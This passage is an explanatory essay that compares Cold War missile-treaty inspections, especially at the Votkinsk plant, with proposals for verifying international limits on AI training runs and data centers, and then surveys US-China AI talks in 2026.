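The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any site connected with missiles. As an agreement became more likely, American officials began to worry that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

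A Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk was the hardest problem. It had produced the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister that left the plant, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25.

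The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory in late 1983 for ways to monitor the exits of such plants. By 1986 the laboratory was working on specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test them. The solution was to keep inspectors at the gate and have them scan the missile's second stage, where the SS-20 and SS-25 differed, so that they could check for a banned missile without seeing the rest of the permitted one.

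The treaty limited access in other ways too. The Americans could permanently monitor only one Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, and the Soviets only one American plant, in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could check the numbers each side had declared, watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that sites had closed. They could also visit at short notice, but only listed sites, and the yearly limit fell from 20 visits to 10 over the 13 years of inspections.

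American officials understood that the Soviets could hide some violations under these rules. In the numerical example, they accepted a lower chance of detection because raising it by the last few percentage points would have exposed too many secrets. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, described the choice similarly in his memoirs. A total ban also made violations easier to prove, because finding one missile of a banned type was enough.

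Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeyev objected that inspections in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but his political colleagues overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze considered the American demands harmless, and later wrote that opposition to inspections was mostly an attempt to hide the military's failings.

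By 1987 the Soviets were offering more access than the Americans wanted. They proposed letting inspectors inside missile plants, while the United States wanted to keep them at the gate. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. But weeks before the signing, the United States was trying to exclude some of its own sites.

The scanner and the limits on access support Coe and Vaynman's theory, because they reduced what inspectors could learn. The change in Moscow supports it less, because the secrets at Soviet bases were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but different leaders judged them less important. If the severity of the trade-off depends only on what leaders believe, historians can easily call it mild whenever a government signs and severe whenever it refuses.

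A change of leadership may also have mattered in its own right. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, between the two rounds of negotiations, and inspections gave him a way to learn more about his own military.

Even with the treaty in force, the two sides kept arguing about small amounts of information. The Soviets complained that the American scanner at Votkinsk recorded images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

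## Could AI laboratories and data centers be inspected in the same way?

Inspectors could walk through a data center much as they walk through an Antarctic station. They could count the chips that train AI models, but they could not tell by looking what the chips were doing. To find out, they would need access to records and software, which are worth far more than anything observers are known to have seen in Antarctica. The most detailed proposals for checking AI agreements therefore use inspectors mainly to confirm what equipment is in the building, and rely on tamper-evident records, sensors and secure computers for most other checks.

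### What an agreement might limit

A company trains an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on text, images or other data. The result is a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Governments worried about the most powerful models could limit the number of calculations in a single training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this kind of limit as a stand-in for a rule about dangerous AI, because such a rule would be hard to write while researchers understand AI safety so poorly.

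The proposals differ on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four would make training illegal above a stated number of operations, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement between the United States and China. Each country could train models of any size, but would have to declare the largest runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

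| Possible rule | What would show a breach | Where inspectors would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | A run with too many operations, or busy chips whose work nobody can explain | Chip logs, power readings, saved copies of the model |
| No large run without a declaration | A run missing from the declarations | The same records, plus any hidden data centers |
| No release before safety tests | A released model that differs from the one tested | Model weights and test results |
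| A human must approve every attack | Software that can attack without approval | Inside weapons and military command systems |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think verification of rules about AI in weapons would still be limited after the same five years. An inspector could examine a drone's camera and warhead, but the rule would concern its software, and the army could install a different version after the inspector left.

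### What outsiders can see

The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute, says that a government checking these rules would want to know where the AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Outsiders can learn much about where the chips are but very little about what they do.

Large data centers are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten measure them in units of the H100, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts of power and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones.

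A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help identify larger sites, if the utility will share them, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

Governments could also track new chips from the factory to the data center, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but might fail to find around a million.

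None of this shows which program ran, for whom or with what result. A hospital group might rent a data center one week to train a model that reads X-rays, and a defence ministry might rent it the next to train one that picks targets. The building would look the same from above both weeks and might use about as much power. Spies could sometimes find out more, but as Harack and colleagues point out, a government that publishes what its spies learned may also reveal how they learned it.

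### A training run between two yearly visits

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of this speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, and reach the limit in about 29 days.

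Inspectors who came once a year, on a random day, would have an 8 per cent chance of arriving during those 29 days. Even if they did, they would see the same racks of machines as on any other day. Unlike an Antarctic runway, a finished training run leaves no mark on the site, and the company could delete its logs and send the weights abroad before anyone came. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring, or records that the company could not alter. Records alone might reveal the run too late. Daley observes that detecting a run after the company has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

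The size of the limit determines how small a site inspectors have to find. The table uses both the same assumptions for each chip and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how visible an undisguised site would be.

| Chips | Power | Visible to satellites? | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 9½ months | 3 days |
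| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell apart from other buildings | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 79 years | 9½ months |

Anyone trying to break a limit of 10^26 operations quickly would need a site visible to satellites, but a site that looks like a supermarket could break a limit of 10^24 in a month. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better training methods get more out of each operation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail.

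Harack and colleagues assume that a company could also spread one training run over several sites with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would then finish in about the same 29 days as one large site, and each might pass for an ordinary commercial data center.

### What a visit could give away

An Antarctic station has few secrets, and its owners publish much of the research done there, whereas a data center may hold its owner's most valuable asset.

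| What a visit could expose | How | Nearest equivalent at an Antarctic station |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the files | None |
| Training methods | Code, logs, talk with engineers | Unpublished research |
| Customers' data | Stored files and network traffic | Staff medical records |
| Chip layouts | A look at the racks and cables | The plan of a laboratory or power plant |
| Military work | Names of users, closed rooms, records of use | Data from a satellite dish |
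| Security weaknesses | Guards, locks, cables, software versions | Few, since hardly anyone could break in |

The difference in the first row matters most. Observers who study a Chinese generator at Qinling cannot take it away, but a spy who copies a model's weights gets the whole product, and the model's owner may not notice.

Harack and colleagues think inspectors using only their eyes and ears would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive during a visit, because they would see little besides the building, equipment and connections they had come to check. This is convincing for weights and training methods, which nobody can learn by looking at a rack, but less so for chip layouts and security weaknesses, since a rival's engineers could learn from the cooling system and its spies from the doors.

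The security risk grows when inspectors ask for records. According to Daley, data on how a country uses its chips could show how quickly it can gather computing power, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its training. A government could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore much more severe for records, which reveal a lot about compliance, than for the parts of an inspection that reveal little.

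Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from military hardware and other sensitive sites. This would recreate a little of Antarctica's isolation, but it would not protect AI companies' secrets. Governments run most Antarctic stations, so the state that accepts inspection also bears the risk of it. An AI treaty would put much of that risk on private companies and their customers, who would not have signed it.

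### Checking without handing over the secrets

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the side checking compliance must confirm that declared work was what the operator says it was and met the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data center.

An operator would first declare its sites and the serial number of every chip. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the listed chips. If 1 per cent were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To stop an operator from moving a serial number to another chip, inspectors could put glitter in glue on each chip and photograph the pattern, which is very hard to copy. Harack and colleagues mention this as a surprisingly low-tech method that might work.

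The next problem is to stop the operator from rewriting its records. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. During training, the operator's machines would regularly hash the code, the data and the current weights, and send only the hashes to the other country. If a dispute arose months later, the operator would produce the files, and inspectors could check that they matched the hashes.

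A matching hash proves that a file has not changed, but the operator might have hashed a false file. Inspectors could test this by re-running part of the training. They would pick a few stretches at random, start from the weights saved at the beginning of each and check whether the declared code and data produced the weights saved at the end. This takes a small fraction of the original computing power. But chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, and a dishonest operator might design code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list such forgeries among the problems researchers still have to solve.

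Re-running declared jobs also would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. For that, they would compare the total work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared. The 100,000 chips in the example would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in a 30-day month. If power meters showed that the chips had been busy all month, but the operator had declared jobs worth only 0.6 × 10^26, about 40 per cent of the work would be missing. The operator might answer that its code was inefficient, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast the declared jobs should have run. As a further check, devices on the cables between chips could record the data that passed through them.

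Somebody still has to examine the secret files, and Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a neutral data center that both countries build, guard and inspect. The operator would bring its encrypted files, the other side would bring its tests, and the computers would release only the results. The tests may need protection too, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

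Inspectors could also interview engineers, and a treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the easiest to introduce, but say their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about high-stakes cases, because a government could choose trusted staff for a secret project and keep them away from interviewers. A whistleblower programme would probably work better against a large company than against an army.

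### What has been built or tested?

The best demonstration so far involved cooperating organisations rather than rival states. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them seeing the others' data.

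Demonstrations like this rely on confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data secret during processing and can certify which program ran. Nvidia already builds it into its newer AI chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. In April 2026 he still described a neutral data center as a potential solution rather than an existing one.

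Work on monitoring devices is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a data center, at the point where its cables exit the building. Two countries could then gather raw evidence about the work inside without trusting the same processor. This would help because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to check a finished advanced chip for hidden features without destroying it. They think engineers could design and install simpler devices outside the chips, perhaps in as little as several months.

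Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits to data centers as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous checks for deception. The paper cites the researchers who defined this level of audit, who do not consider it feasible yet.

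Export controls may provide practice for inspecting data centers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centers, including live tours in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. Unlike in an Antarctic inspection, the host operates the camera. The paper suggests that methods tested for export controls could later support AI agreements.

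Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### Which parts of the old treaties would carry over?

Governments have had to alter the Antarctic model each time they applied it elsewhere. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* notes that regional differences could limit attempts to copy it, and gives outer space and the seabed as examples. Data centers differ from Antarctic stations much more than lunar bases do.

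**Advance declarations** would carry over best. Most of the methods above start from a declared list of sites, chips or training runs, and a site missing from the list would itself be suspicious. But almost no party to the Antarctic Treaty reports its military personnel and equipment, so a blank entry proves nothing. An AI agreement would have to treat a missing declaration as a breach from the start, before blank entries became normal.

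**Overhead observation** would work for large sites, provided it came from satellites. The Antarctic right to fly anywhere would be much harder to obtain over Virginia or Inner Mongolia, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can deny access to its airspace. Governments could instead borrow rules from Cold War missile treaties against interfering with another state's satellites and other national technical means, or hiding things from them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses against such interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties. In an AI treaty, a clause against concealment could forbid disguising a data center's cooling equipment.

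Short notice would help inspectors count chips, since nobody could remove 100,000 of them in the 36 hours' notice that the Americans gave Jang Bogo station. But it would do little to help them catch a forbidden program, because an operator could stop it within minutes. If the records were tamper-evident, inspectors could give a week's notice and lose very little, and the host would have time to protect its customers' data.

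Companies would find it hard to accept national observers, because a Chinese official skilled enough to inspect an American laboratory would also be skilled enough to understand its secrets. International staff would cause less alarm, but the companies under inspection could hire the best of them away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

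The same study found that two-party treaties used the parties' own nationals as inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. It recommends a new international body for a global AI treaty. The figures fit that advice, but even the larger treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time, and a deal between only the United States and China would be more like the two-party cases.

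**Reciprocity** suits two countries that both have large data centers. It is less attractive to whichever is ahead, because the country that is behind would learn more from equal inspection rights. Daley thinks a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to accept monitoring. Export controls complicate matters further, because a full count of China's chips would show how many restricted American chips it had obtained.

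**The consultation ladder** of the Seabed Treaty would be too slow. It has no deadlines, and a company could finish the training run in the example while diplomats were arranging the first meeting. It also ends at the Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. But consultation would be useful for clearing up false alarms, such as a suspicious power load that turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine. An AI version would need to require operators to preserve all records as soon as a question arises, and to set a deadline of days for an answer.

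States also hesitate to accuse each other. For example, none has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation. This could work well if the parties agreed beforehand on what counted as unusual, but that would probably be difficult. Each would want a trigger sensitive enough to catch the other but not so sensitive that it brought inspectors to its own military sites.

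### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with arms treaties. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, inspections and limits cannot work for model weights, hours of chip use or engineering talent. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. Instead of arms control, they want Washington to restrict China's access to chips and software.

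Dodge and Hochberg are right about the legal brief. Counting chips cannot show what people do with a finished model, which is a good reason to doubt agreements about use. Their claim about chip use is weaker, because chips are physical objects that need power and cooling and come from a few factories. They rely on the same facts when they call for stricter export controls. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can probably track them well enough to support a limited agreement. Dodge and Hochberg reply, in effect, that it does neither well, and cite a case in Singapore where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips.

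Vaynman and Volpe's theory would also make AI a hard case, like cyber weapons, because it has so many uses. Harack and colleagues answer that AI is much easier to check than cyber weapons. A few hundred dollars' worth of equipment may be enough to make a cyber weapon, while training even a moderately important AI system cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. They also say that earlier pessimists did not consider computing methods that protect secrets.

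Daley thinks the methods of arms control can be applied to AI, but not its strategic logic. Some nuclear agreements lasted because neither side could escape the other's missiles, and an AI race that one side might win outright lacks that reason for restraint. He also doubts that better technology will settle disputes over inspection. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections.

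He expects something similar with AI. Fear of spying would lead governments to restrict access, restricted access would leave doubts, and opponents at home would use the doubts to demand more access. This seems a more serious problem than any of the technical ones, because every method has some error rate and an opponent can always call it too high. The 2023 paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* added that states would probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority. It has since become a higher one.

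### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

The United States and China tried again in September 2026. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office, with the Treasury Secretary leading the US side. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the talks took place even as Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails.

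Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official statements, which are almost identical. They promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions verification, inspection or any limit that inspectors could check.

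The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

The most specific result came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would be one of the hardest promises to verify, because an inspector at a command post could confirm that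 an officer sits in front of the screen, but not that the officer has time to question the computer's recommendations.

The incident channel is closer to the first step of the Seabed Treaty's procedure, since it gives each government a way to ask questions. The dialogue could also prepare for verification before either side commits to a limit. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Governments later built its ideas into the treaty that bans all nuclear tests. He wants American and Chinese engineers to test monitoring methods together in the same way, but in much shorter rounds.
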